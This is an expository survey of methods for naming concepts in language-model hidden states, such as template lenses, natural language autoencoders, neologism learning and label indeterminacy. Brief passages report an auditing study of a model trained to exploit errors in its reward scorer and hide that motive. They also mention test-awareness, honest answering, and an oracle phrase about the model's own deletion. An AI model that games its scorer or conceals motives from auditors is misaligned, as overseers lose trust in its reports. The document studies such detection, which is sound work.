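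It is hard to compute a J-lens vector for a word like "blackmail" because the model writes the word in pieces, and the probability of the second piece depends on the first already being there. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call a template lens. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one, on varied topics and in varied styles, that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They then averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of a word's passages to get μ_w, and calculated the template

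t_w = ( Σ + λI )⁻¹ ( μ_w − μ )

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. A hidden state has a large dot product with t_w if it resembles the states in which the model is about to say w. If hidden states were Gaussian, Stein's lemma would make the template roughly equal to the average effect of a small step on the probability of w, which is close to what the J-lens measures.

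The template lens showed the full words "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the J-lens showed fragments. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". On questions whose hidden intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the template lens did about equally well at every length, and about as well as the J-lens on single-token concepts.

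The template lens takes its labels from the passages, and these labels can be wrong because a template picks up whatever the passages for one word share and the others lack. A passage that leads naturally to "blackmail" probably mentions secrets and threats, and could often end in "extortion" instead. Like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlation, and it sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers. A few words also ranked high on many unrelated transcripts, and the researchers removed them from the list. Even at the last layer, the word that the model wrote next was among the template lens's top ten only 67 per cent of the time.

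The template lens also needs its list of words in advance. Gurnee and colleagues removed this requirement by training one model to turn any phrase into a template vector, and a second, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to a given hidden state. When they tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the oracle's phrases just before the return statement of a faulty function was "delete keys while iterating". This phrase describes the bug, whereas a list containing "delete" and "keys" would leave the reader to guess it. The phrases explained an average of 31 per cent of the variance of the hidden states after whitening, so even this much larger set of names leaves most of the variance unexplained.

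At most positions, the oracle's phrases looked like predictions of upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places they often read like comments on the situation. In an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, the oracle gave "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp, while Claude's own continuation from that point was "2 hours ago". Readers can't check such comments against what the model writes next, as they can with predictions.

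### Asking a question

A question can name a concept using only the output tokens "yes" and "no". Let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?". After the model processes s followed by q, its log-odds for "yes" against "no" are f(sq) · ( g(yes) − g(no) ). These log-odds describe the text, but they come from f(sq), the hidden state after the question. To name something in the earlier state f(s), we need a link between f(s) and f(sq).

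Marconato and colleagues call the link relational linearity. A model linearly represents the question q on a space Γ if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

P f(sq) = P ( A f(s) + a )

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in Γ. For a yes-or-no question, Γ is the line through g(yes) − g(no). Taking the dot product of both sides with that difference gives

log [ p(yes | sq) / p(no | sq) ] = f(s) · w + b

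with w = Aᵀ( g(yes) − g(no) ) and b = a · ( g(yes) − g(no) ). So w is a direction that one can read before anybody asks the question, and the question serves as its name. We get w by pulling the difference between two rows back through the question, much as the J-lens pulls rows back through the later layers.

Suppose we add "yes" and "no" to the vocabulary of the hot/cold model and ask whether the text describes good weather for flying a kite. No token names this concept. If the direction w is (1, 2) and b is −1, the state (2, 1) gives log-odds of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so "yes" is about 20 times as likely as "no". In the earlier transformed model, the state is (3, 1) and w becomes (1, 1), so the log-odds are still 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The coordinates of w have changed, but the question is still a correct label for it.

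Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues gives a general condition for this to work. The equivalence theorem leaves out the parts of the hidden states and rows that never affect a logit. If a model linearly represents q on Γ, and both Γ and the directions pulled back from it lie within what remains, then every model with the same next-token probabilities also linearly represents q. Under the diversity condition nothing is left out, so this requirement is always met.

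The hot/cold model's unread third coordinate, which might mark sarcastic texts, shows why the condition is necessary. The model could answer "Is this sarcastic?" correctly, but so could an equivalent model that has noise in that coordinate and computes the answer only after the question appears. Only the first model would have a direction for sarcasm before the question appears.

A question can also confirm a name that comes from tokens. The difference between the rows for "Rome" and "Roma" gives a direction that might represent English versus Italian. Marconato and colleagues describe the case where a state's position along that direction also determines whether the model would reply "English" or "Italian" if asked which of the two languages the text is in. The word pair and the question would then support the same label, which is better evidence than either alone.

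This is probably the strongest result available for concepts that have a question but no token, because it ties the label to the output probabilities without requiring a word for the concept. But it rests on the strong assumption that the equation holds exactly for every text, and the theorem doesn't show that any trained model satisfies it. Marconato and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and colleagues (2024) that found evidence of such linear relations in the hidden layers of real models, but the theorem only covers the last hidden state. The definition also admits empty cases. For example, an instruction to reply "42" whatever the text says satisfies it with a matrix of zeros, so the direction it names is also zero.

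The model may also work out the answer only when it reads the question. For example, Claude used the right part of speech, but "adjective" didn't appear in its J-lens readout until someone asked about it. If the answer depends on the earlier state in a complicated way, or on other positions in the text, the outputs determine the answer but there is no single direction for the question to name.

### Describing a hidden state in sentences

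Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, raise a related objection to asking a model whether it believed it was being tested. The model might not have inferred this until it was asked, and it might not answer honestly. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a description from one hidden state, without a question or access to the text.

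An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a token's input vector and writes a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and produces a vector. Training rewards the pair when this vector is close to the original state. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

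FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the hidden states)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average state. Training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.7 for an NLA trained on a Qwen model with 20,000 documents.

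The descriptions contain information about the model. The researchers ran five tests in which they knew something that the state should contain, such as a user's occupation. All three NLAs improved on these tests during training, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." At the line break, before Claude had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two vectors to steer Claude. With strong enough steering, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house"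 became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools. These rates are low, but the motive is a good example of a concept that takes a sentence to express.

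The NLA's descriptions also contain made-up details. The description of the couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text, and the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by other methods. These results concern claims about the text, which can be checked against it. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's beliefs are wrong equally often.

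### Could a private code do as well?

A description can allow accurate reconstruction even if it means something different to us than it does to the model. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cold" whenever it should write "hot", and the reconstructor read "cold" as "hot". Every description of temperature would be wrong, but the reconstructed vectors would be just as accurate, so the score on the training objective would be the same.

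Something like this happened in early experiments when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the practice on summaries. Some of the NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The practice and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model keep the text readable. So the words get their meaning from two copies of a model already trained on English, and from summaries containing another model's guesses about a language model's internal state, rather than from the reconstruction score.

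The researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information is not in the exact wording or order. But these tests wouldn't necessarily catch a consistent swap of "hot" and "cold", because a reconstructor that had learned to take "cold" as hot might well treat "froid" the same way. The edited couplet is a more useful test for this. Writing "mouse" into the description made Claude write about a mouse, which should not have happened if the pair had given the word a private meaning.

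A rise in FVE is not evidence that the descriptions are becoming more truthful, because the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction kept improving. Removing a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Like the J-space's share of variance, the FVE depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates with variances of 7 and 3, and a description lets the reconstructor recover the first perfectly and the second not at all. The FVE is 0.7. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the model's outputs stay the same, but the second variance rises to 300 and the same description's FVE falls to about 0.02. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the description covers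 70 per cent of what affects the model's outputs.

The oracle lens leaves less room for a private code because its reconstructor learns to produce template vectors before the oracle trains and stays fixed during that training. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect it to invent less, but it also reconstructs much less of the state.

Training a verbalizer on questions with known answers also ties its descriptions to their ordinary meaning. Karvonen and colleagues introduced such verbalizers, called activation oracles, in December 2025. A researcher might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record a hidden state from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about the topic from that state alone. An oracle that swapped "hot" and "cold" would answer incorrectly, so the training data rule out private codes for the concepts they cover. For other concepts, such as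 a model's unstated motives, the label depends on how well the oracle generalises.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found two weaknesses. Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also gave confident false answers, which were harder to recognise than an NLA's inventions because the question already suggests a plausible answer. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?". NLA descriptions did mention Russian unprompted for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They led the researchers to faulty training data, where the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. However, these oracles used one narrow set of questions,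 and better training might reduce both problems.

### Teaching a model a new word

All of these methods use existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent new ones, because a model's concepts may differ from ours even when they seem to match. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. If it is called "sentiment", people may assume that it always matches the human concept, which a new name such as "sentiment-M" would not imply.

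The paper accepts that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but argues that the description would often be too cumbersome, as if we had no word for "house" and had to explain the idea every time. This is a weaker claim than the title's suggestion that the existing vocabulary can't express some concepts. It means only that new words make concepts easier to handle and combine.

Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding a token with its own input vector and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They put the token into prompts, as in "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust its vector until the model's replies resemble a set of examples. In one experiment, they trained a word on varied answers and then asked Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and after 100 tries it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having guessed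 a randomly chosen number. With the word, its guesses became much more varied.

Another word stood for a response that Gemma itself rates as good. The training examples were the replies that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When asked for replies that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for replies that were "extremely not" good, it wrote ones that averaged 3.2, and in one example it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The training had never combined the word with "not", so Gemma had learned to some extent to use it like an ordinary word.

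*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more thoroughly. In its version, the model can take a new word as input but cannot output it, because the output vocabulary stays the same. The word therefore has no row in the unembedding, so no lens can show it. Its meaning must come from the examples, and the only evidence for that meaning is how the word changes the probabilities of ordinary tokens.

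The researchers taught Gemma-3-4B seven words, each from 2,100 training examples, without ever giving it a definition, and then asked it what the words meant. It defined the word for deliberately wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check each definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's normal replies and the training examples each kind of prompt closed.

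| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves, but they were only partly Gemma's work. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. Gemini could use the style of the answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", it relied on how often the word appeared in the answers rather than on an explanation of it.

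### Synonyms that only machines accept

Some of the one-word synonyms worked even though a person would not have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word.

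The choice of word in "Give me a ___ answer" matters. Of Gemma's suggestions, "statement" closed 86 per cent of the gap and "record" closed none, which is evidence against the idea that any odd word makes the replies shorter. A test with many unrelated words would settle the point better.

The synonyms may also reflect where the training started. The vector for short answers began as a copy of the vector for "accurate", and after training, Gemma's synonyms for the new word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The vector for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the vector for "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The second set of synonyms had almost no effect on the replies, even though the new word itself worked perfectly. When asked to define that word, Gemma apparently described what was left of the old meaning.

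Machine-only synonyms show a limit of checking labels by their effects. "Lack" passes this test fairly well because it has roughly the same effect on the model as the new word. But someone who read "lack" as the concept's name would misunderstand the concept. The test shows only that two expressions have similar effects, so a person still has to find out whether the model uses either of them as people do.

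The paper's last experiment concerns a concept that has no everyday name. An answer counts as "likely" if Gemini gives it a clearly higher average probability than a reference answer. The researchers trained three new words together, for "likely", "short" and "numerical" answers. When the prompt used the new word for "likely", the model gave a likely answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained examples instead.

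But the word for "short" produced likely answers even more often, at 72 per cent, and 63 per cent of the answers to "likely" were short. An observer could hardly tell from these replies which word was which. The difference shows when each word is combined with "numerical". The model gave short answers 40 per cent of the time when asked for short, numerical ones, but only 4 per cent when asked for likely, numerical ones. Hewitt and colleagues take the second figure as evidence that "likely" doesn't just mean "short" to the model. However, the first request also produced likely answers more than twice as often as the second, 55 per cent against 24, so it is doubtful how well the model learned the intended meaning.

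### Chess concepts without words

People can also learn a machine's concept from examples. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its outputs are moves, so no vocabulary of words could have named its concepts. Earlier researchers had looked inside chess programs for human ideas such as king safety. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that human players did not yet have, and taught them to four grandmasters through examples rather than verbal definitions. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded, and note that all four players had won world championship titles. They think the choice of pupils mattered, because a concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already understands.

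Like Gemma with a new word, the grandmasters had to infer a concept from examples, and an observer could judge what either had learned only by what they did next. A player who chooses AlphaZero's move in a new position has learned something that applies there, but may still have a different idea of why the move is good.

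## When the outputs leave two labelings equally good

Two people could label a hidden concept in a language model differently and still both predict every output correctly. One way to look for such cases is to swap the labels and see whether any output would have to change.

### The exchange test

Suppose the only hidden concept is the language of the text. In the model of text that Liu and colleagues use, the probability of each next token depends on two tables. One lists how probable French and English are given the text so far, and the other lists how often each token occurs in each language. If we exchange "French" and "English" in the first table only, the tables wrongly predict that a French sentence will continue in English. If we exchange the names in both tables, all the output probabilities stay the same, because each language keeps its own tokens.

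A test for label indeterminacy has to hold fixed what we already know about the labels, such as that "roi" is a French word. Otherwise the double exchange, which works for any concept but implies that "roi" is an English word, would make every label indeterminate. A concept is label-indeterminate if we can exchange its values, or the names of several concepts, without changing any output probability or contradicting what we already know. A hidden coordinate that doesn't affect any token's probability is an easy example.

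Exchanging values two at a time will not reveal every alternative labeling. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with three hidden values, where each must be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. The intended values are 0, 1 and 2. Exchanging any two of them breaks a rule, but raising all three by one gives 1, 2 and 0, which obeys every rule. Similarly, if we knew only which day of the week follows which, we could not exchange the names Monday and Thursday, but we could move every name forward by a day.

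Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules leaves only one labeling is coNP-complete. So there is probably no method that is fast for every large set of rules, although a second labeling is easy to check once someone has found it.

### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

Logicians have used a similar test since 1900, when Alessandro Padoa proposed a way to show that a word in a theory cannot be defined from the theory's other words. They look for two interpretations that satisfy the theory and agree on all the other words but disagree on that one.

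Take a theory in which every child has one mother and one father, both are the child's parents, and nobody is both a mother and a father. Suppose we have a list of each child's parents that doesn't give their sex. If we exchange "mother" and "father" throughout, the theory still holds and the list is the same, so "parent" alone cannot define "mother". If we also know who is a woman, and we add to the theory that mothers are women and fathers are not, the exchange makes the theory false.

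In 1953 Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". If a theory and the interpretation of its other words allow only one interpretation of a word, then the theory implies an explicit definition of that word, such as "a mother is a parent who is a woman".

In a language model, the tokens correspond to the words we already understand, and the latent concept to the word we want to define, but the analogy is loose. A logical theory has explicit axioms, while the reader has to supply the link between the label "French" and "roi". Labelings can also differ in how well they fit a set of probabilities, whereas an interpretation either satisfies a theory or doesn't. If one labeling fits only slightly worse than another, a limited sample of text may not reveal the difference.

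Beth's theorem also guarantees a definition one can write down. If the output probabilities fix a concept, some function of them gives the concept's value, but that function might involve thousands of tokens and look nothing like a definition a person would use.

### Two hidden bits

Suppose a model has two hidden bits and outputs either their sum or their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The table shows what happens when we exchange 0 and 1 in both bits.

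| Hidden bits | After the exchange | Exclusive-or, before and after | Sum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both hidden bits never changes their exclusive-or, so no amount of output could determine which hidden state to call 1. The swap does change their sum when the bits are equal, because two zeros add up to 0 and two ones to 2, so only the correct labeling fits the outputs. If equal pairs never occurred, the sum would always be 1 and both labelings would fit. Whether a label is anchored can thus depend on which cases occur as well as on the rule that produces the output.

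The sum still doesn't determine which bit is the first and which is the second. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues make this point in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) about programs that add two handwritten digits. A programmer might create ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, but a trained network could swap the two sets and still get every sum correct.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

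In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network identifies concepts in an image, and logical rules written by people calculate the answer from those concepts. Training usually checks only the answer, so the network can learn the wrong concepts without penalty. A network that learns the wrong concepts but still fits the training answers as well as possible has learned a reasoning shortcut.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Because the rule treats the two alike, a network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian still stops every time. If someone later reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

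The paper also gives a way to count the labelings that fit. Let g be the true concepts in an example, β the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and α a map from the true concepts to those that the network reports. The number of perfect solutions is the number of maps α for which

β( α(g) ) = β(g) for every g in the training data

One of these maps is correct, and the others are shortcuts. The exclusive-or of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so four of the eight combinations give each answer. Each combination can map to any of the four that share its answer, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 maps. The sum of two bits allows only four maps, because only 01 and 10 have the same sum, and each can map to either.

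Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on all possible combinations of concepts, until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. Every model for the three-bit exclusive-or had learned a shortcut, and so had 83 to 100 per cent of the models that added handwritten digits. When they forced the network to identify each concept separately, the shortcuts disappeared in both tasks.

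For the exclusive-or, this success probably depended on the odd number of bits. The simplest way to separate the concepts is to apply the same small network to each one. If that network swaps 0 and 1, it gets every answer wrong with three bits but would get every answer right with two.

Separation also failed when the training data left out most combinations. In one task, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and in each pair the digits were either both even or both odd. An even pair can have the same sum as an odd one, as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 do, so a network can mistake even digits for odd ones and vice versa. The systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. (The score, F1, falls both when a system misses cases and when it reports false ones.)

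Training on a second task helped more. Systems that learned only to add certain pairs of digits scored almost zero on the digits, and those that learned only to multiply them scored 38 to 78. Systems that learned both scored at least 98, because a wrong labeling had to preserve both the sums and the products.

A few correct labels can also determine which labeling is right. Takemura and colleagues describe four images of the digits 0 to 3, where the first and last digits must add up to 3 and the middle two must also add up to 3. If each image gets a different digit, eight labelings fit. Knowing that the first image is 0 leaves two, and also knowing that the second is 1 leaves only the correct one.

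This suggests that language models should have fewer concepts with indeterminate labels than these small systems do. Each text in which a concept matters is in effect another task, and a wrong labeling has to give the right probabilities in all of them to fit the outputs equally well. The concept "French", for example, affects word order and the choice of words for kings, weather and food.

A language model learns its concepts together with the rule that maps them to tokens, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that learn both. It derives conditions under which the data determine the concepts and the rule, but finds that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

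### Words that occur under only one topic

Under one assumption about the vocabulary, a model can learn both its concepts and its rule and still have only one solution. This result is for topic models, an older kind of statistical model of text in which each topic is a list of word probabilities and each document is a mixture of topics. If a document is 30 per cent about football and 70 per cent about cooking, its words come from the two lists in those proportions. We see only the words and have to infer the topics and the proportions.

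An anchor word is one that occurs under only one topic. In 2012, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra proved that an efficient algorithm can recover the topics from a large enough collection of documents if every topic has an anchor word that isn't too rare and the topics vary independently enough from document to document.

The proof relies on which words occur together. Suppose "goalkeeper" occurs only under football and "oven" only under cooking. Each word has a profile of how often the other words occur in the same documents. A word like "warm" occurs under both topics, so its profile is a weighted average of the profiles of "goalkeeper" and "oven". The anchor words are those whose profiles are not averages of others, so one can find them without knowing the topics. The weights for "warm" then show how much it occurs under each topic.

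Without anchor words, different topics can produce the same documents. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, the two topics are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the first topic's share of a document ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The topics (0.44, 0.3, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.3, 0.44) give exactly the same documents if we change each share w to (5w − 1)/3, and a third pair of topics also fits.

| Topics | First topic's share of the document (0.275, 0.3, 0.425) | First topic's share of the document (0.425, 0.3, 0.275) |
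|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0.44, 0.3, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.3, 0.44) | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Only the last pair has an anchor word for each topic, so a method that assumes anchor words would choose that pair even if the first pair had produced the documents. Because all three pairs fit the documents perfectly, the words alone are not enough to detect this mistake or to confirm that the hidden topics have anchor words.

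The assumption is reasonable for some concepts. For example, we know from outside the model that "dans" is a French word and rarely occurs in English text. The assumption is much less plausible for a speaker's tone or intent, since a sarcastic remark can use the same words as a sincere one. Even a perfect anchor word may be a poor name for its concept. "Goalkeeper" would identify its topic, but we still wouldn't know whether to call that topic "football" or "team sports".

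### From token probabilities to concept probabilities

Liu and colleagues have a theorem that relates a language model's last hidden state directly to the concepts behind the text, which the theorems about pairs of models do not do. Liu and colleagues state it as

f(x) ≈ A [ log p(c | x) ] + b

The square brackets list the log-probability of every possible setting of the concepts, given the text so far. A is a matrix and b is a vector that doesn't depend on the text.

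The derivation starts from an exact way to split a token's log-probability into averages over the settings c:

log p(y | x) = E[ log p(c | x) ] + E[ log p(y | c) ] − E[ log p(c | x, y) ]

Each average E weights a setting c by p(c | y), its probability given only that the next token is y. The first term contains the text's information about the concepts. The second is the same for every text and becomes part of b. The third is an error term, which must be negligible for the theorem to apply. We then subtract the same equation for a pivot token y0 and combine the resulting equations for enough tokens to solve for f(x), as in the proof of the linear theorem.

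The solution gives A = D⁻¹C. Each row of D is the difference between one token's unembedding row and the pivot's, and each row of C is the difference between the concept probabilities that go with the same two tokens:

entry of C for token y and setting c = p(c | y) − p(c | y0)

The matrix C links tokens to concepts. Suppose French and English are equally common, and so are the tokens "restaurant" and "hotel". If 60 per cent of the occurrences of "restaurant" and 40 per cent of the occurrences of "hotel" are in French text, the row of C for "restaurant", with "hotel" as the pivot, is 0.2 for French and −0.2 for English. According to the formula, the log-odds of "restaurant" against "hotel" are then 0.2 times the log-odds of French against English.

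### Does the theorem name the concepts?

We can read D from the unembedding, but we cannot observe C or p(c | x) in the model. If we swap the names "French" and "English" in both C and p(c | x), their product stays the same. The swap implies that "restaurant" is more typical of English than "hotel" is, so someone who knows how people use the two words can reject it. With the theorem alone, we can recover a mixture of concept probabilities, but we need to know C to name the concepts.

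Single concepts are also hard to recover from the mixture. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 possible settings, so for GPT-2 Small the matrix A would have 768 rows and over a million columns, and a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse. Liu and colleagues' conference abstract calls the linear transformation "invertible", but a later version of the paper omits the word. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call separating the concepts an ill-posed problem, because many different sets of concept probabilities could produce the same hidden state. They choose among these sets by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any text.

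Other theorems also leave the concepts unnamed. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that comparing enough different classes of things, such as sharks and turtles, can reveal the concepts that distinguish them. But the method recovers the concepts in an arbitrary order, each on an arbitrary scale. One recovered variable might track how sleek an animal's body is, but nothing would indicate that it represents sleekness or which end of its scale means "sleek".

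In experiments, the names usually come from labelled examples. Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", which differ in one known respect. For each set, they averaged the difference between the paired words' hidden states and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart. Each classifier mostly lined up with the average difference for its own concept and not with the others, even when they calculated the two from different halves of the pairs. This is good evidence that the concepts have linear directions, but the researchers knew what to call each direction because they had chosen the word pairs.

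Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, likewise matched SAE features to labels for the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of sentences. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but fully capturing a concept usually took about ten features. Steering with the best feature for one concept also often changed others. So even a correctly labeled feature can capture only part of its concept and affect other concepts when used for steering.

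### A condition that weakens the link

To keep the error term small, the theorem requires that knowing a single token changes the distribution over concepts only slightly. It measures the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. It is 0.2 for "restaurant" and "hotel" but close to 1 for "roi" and "king", because each of the latter two words almost identifies the language.

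The condition that tokens carry little information about the concepts seems to be the opposite of what the theorem about topic models requires, since an anchor word is useful because it identifies its topic. Both conditions can hold in one vocabulary, because the new one applies only to the tokens that the proof uses to solve for f(x). For GPT-2 Small, this would require 769 tokens that carry little information about the concepts but still meet the diversity condition. Liu and colleagues consider it plausible that tokens behave this way, because each concept can produce many different tokens, but they acknowledge that it is hard to verify.

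There is a more serious problem. The condition makes the entries of C small, and C is the only thing that connects the formula to particular concepts. Let ε be the probability that remains for all but the most likely setting once we know both the text and the next token. The paper's bound on the error is roughly

2 × (total variation distance) × |log ε| + δ

where δ limits how differently two next tokens can change the probability of any setting. The theorem covers the limit in which ε and δ go to zero and the distance shrinks fast enough for the whole bound to vanish. But the concept term also shrinks with the distance, so a vanishing error doesn't show that the concept term is the larger of the two.

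The restaurant example shows the difficulty. The constant is zero here, so the formula should give the log-odds of "restaurant" against "hotel" directly.

| Probability that the text is French | Actual log-odds | Log-odds according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.40 | 1.38 |

Even in a text that is certainly French, "restaurant" is only one and a half times as likely as "hotel", so the actual log-odds level off at about 0.41, while the formula's value grows without limit as the probability of French approaches 1. Using less informative tokens doesn't fix this. If the shares of French are 51 and 49 per cent instead of 60 and 40, then at a probability of 0.99 the actual log-odds fall to about 0.04 and the formula's value to about 0.09, which is still more than twice too large. The formula is most accurate when the language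 is in doubt, but the theorem is about the limit in which the concepts are almost certain.

Liu and colleagues tried to check their condition using the 27 classifiers as a stand-in for the true concept probabilities. They found distances between 0.08 and 0.29, and the product of the distance and |log ε| was always below 0.09. But the product was small because their estimate of ε was 0.75, which is far from zero. With the same distances and an ε of 0.01, the product would be as high as 1.35. The 27 concepts do have linear directions, but this theorem doesn't yet explain them.

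### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, we know the hidden concepts exactly. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. Its tokens are the 60 squares that are empty at the start of a game, so no token refers to a colour or a player. What the model has learned about the board can show only in the probabilities it gives to squares as the next move.

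A move is legal if it traps one or more of the opponent's stones in a straight line between the new stone and another stone of the same colour. Suppose there are three squares in a row: the first holds a black stone, the second holds a white stone, and the third is empty.

| Stones | Player to move | Does this row make the empty square legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white | Black | Yes |
| White, black (colours exchanged) | White (also exchanged) | Yes |
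| White, black (colours exchanged) | Black (not exchanged) | No |

If we swap the colours of all the stones and both players throughout a game, the list of moves stays the same, because legality depends only on whether a stone's colour matches that of the player to move. The names "black" and "white" are therefore label-indeterminate, just as 0 and 1 are when the output is an exclusive-or.

Unlike the colour labels, "mine" and "yours" can be checked against the model's outputs. If we exchange them and keep the rules of the game, different squares become legal, so the swapped labels would no longer match the outputs.

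We can still define "black" as the colour of the player who moved first, as the rules of Othello do. Except when a player has to pass, the number of moves so far shows whose turn it is, which makes it easy to translate between "black" and "mine". The two descriptions contain the same information about the board and fit the outputs equally well.

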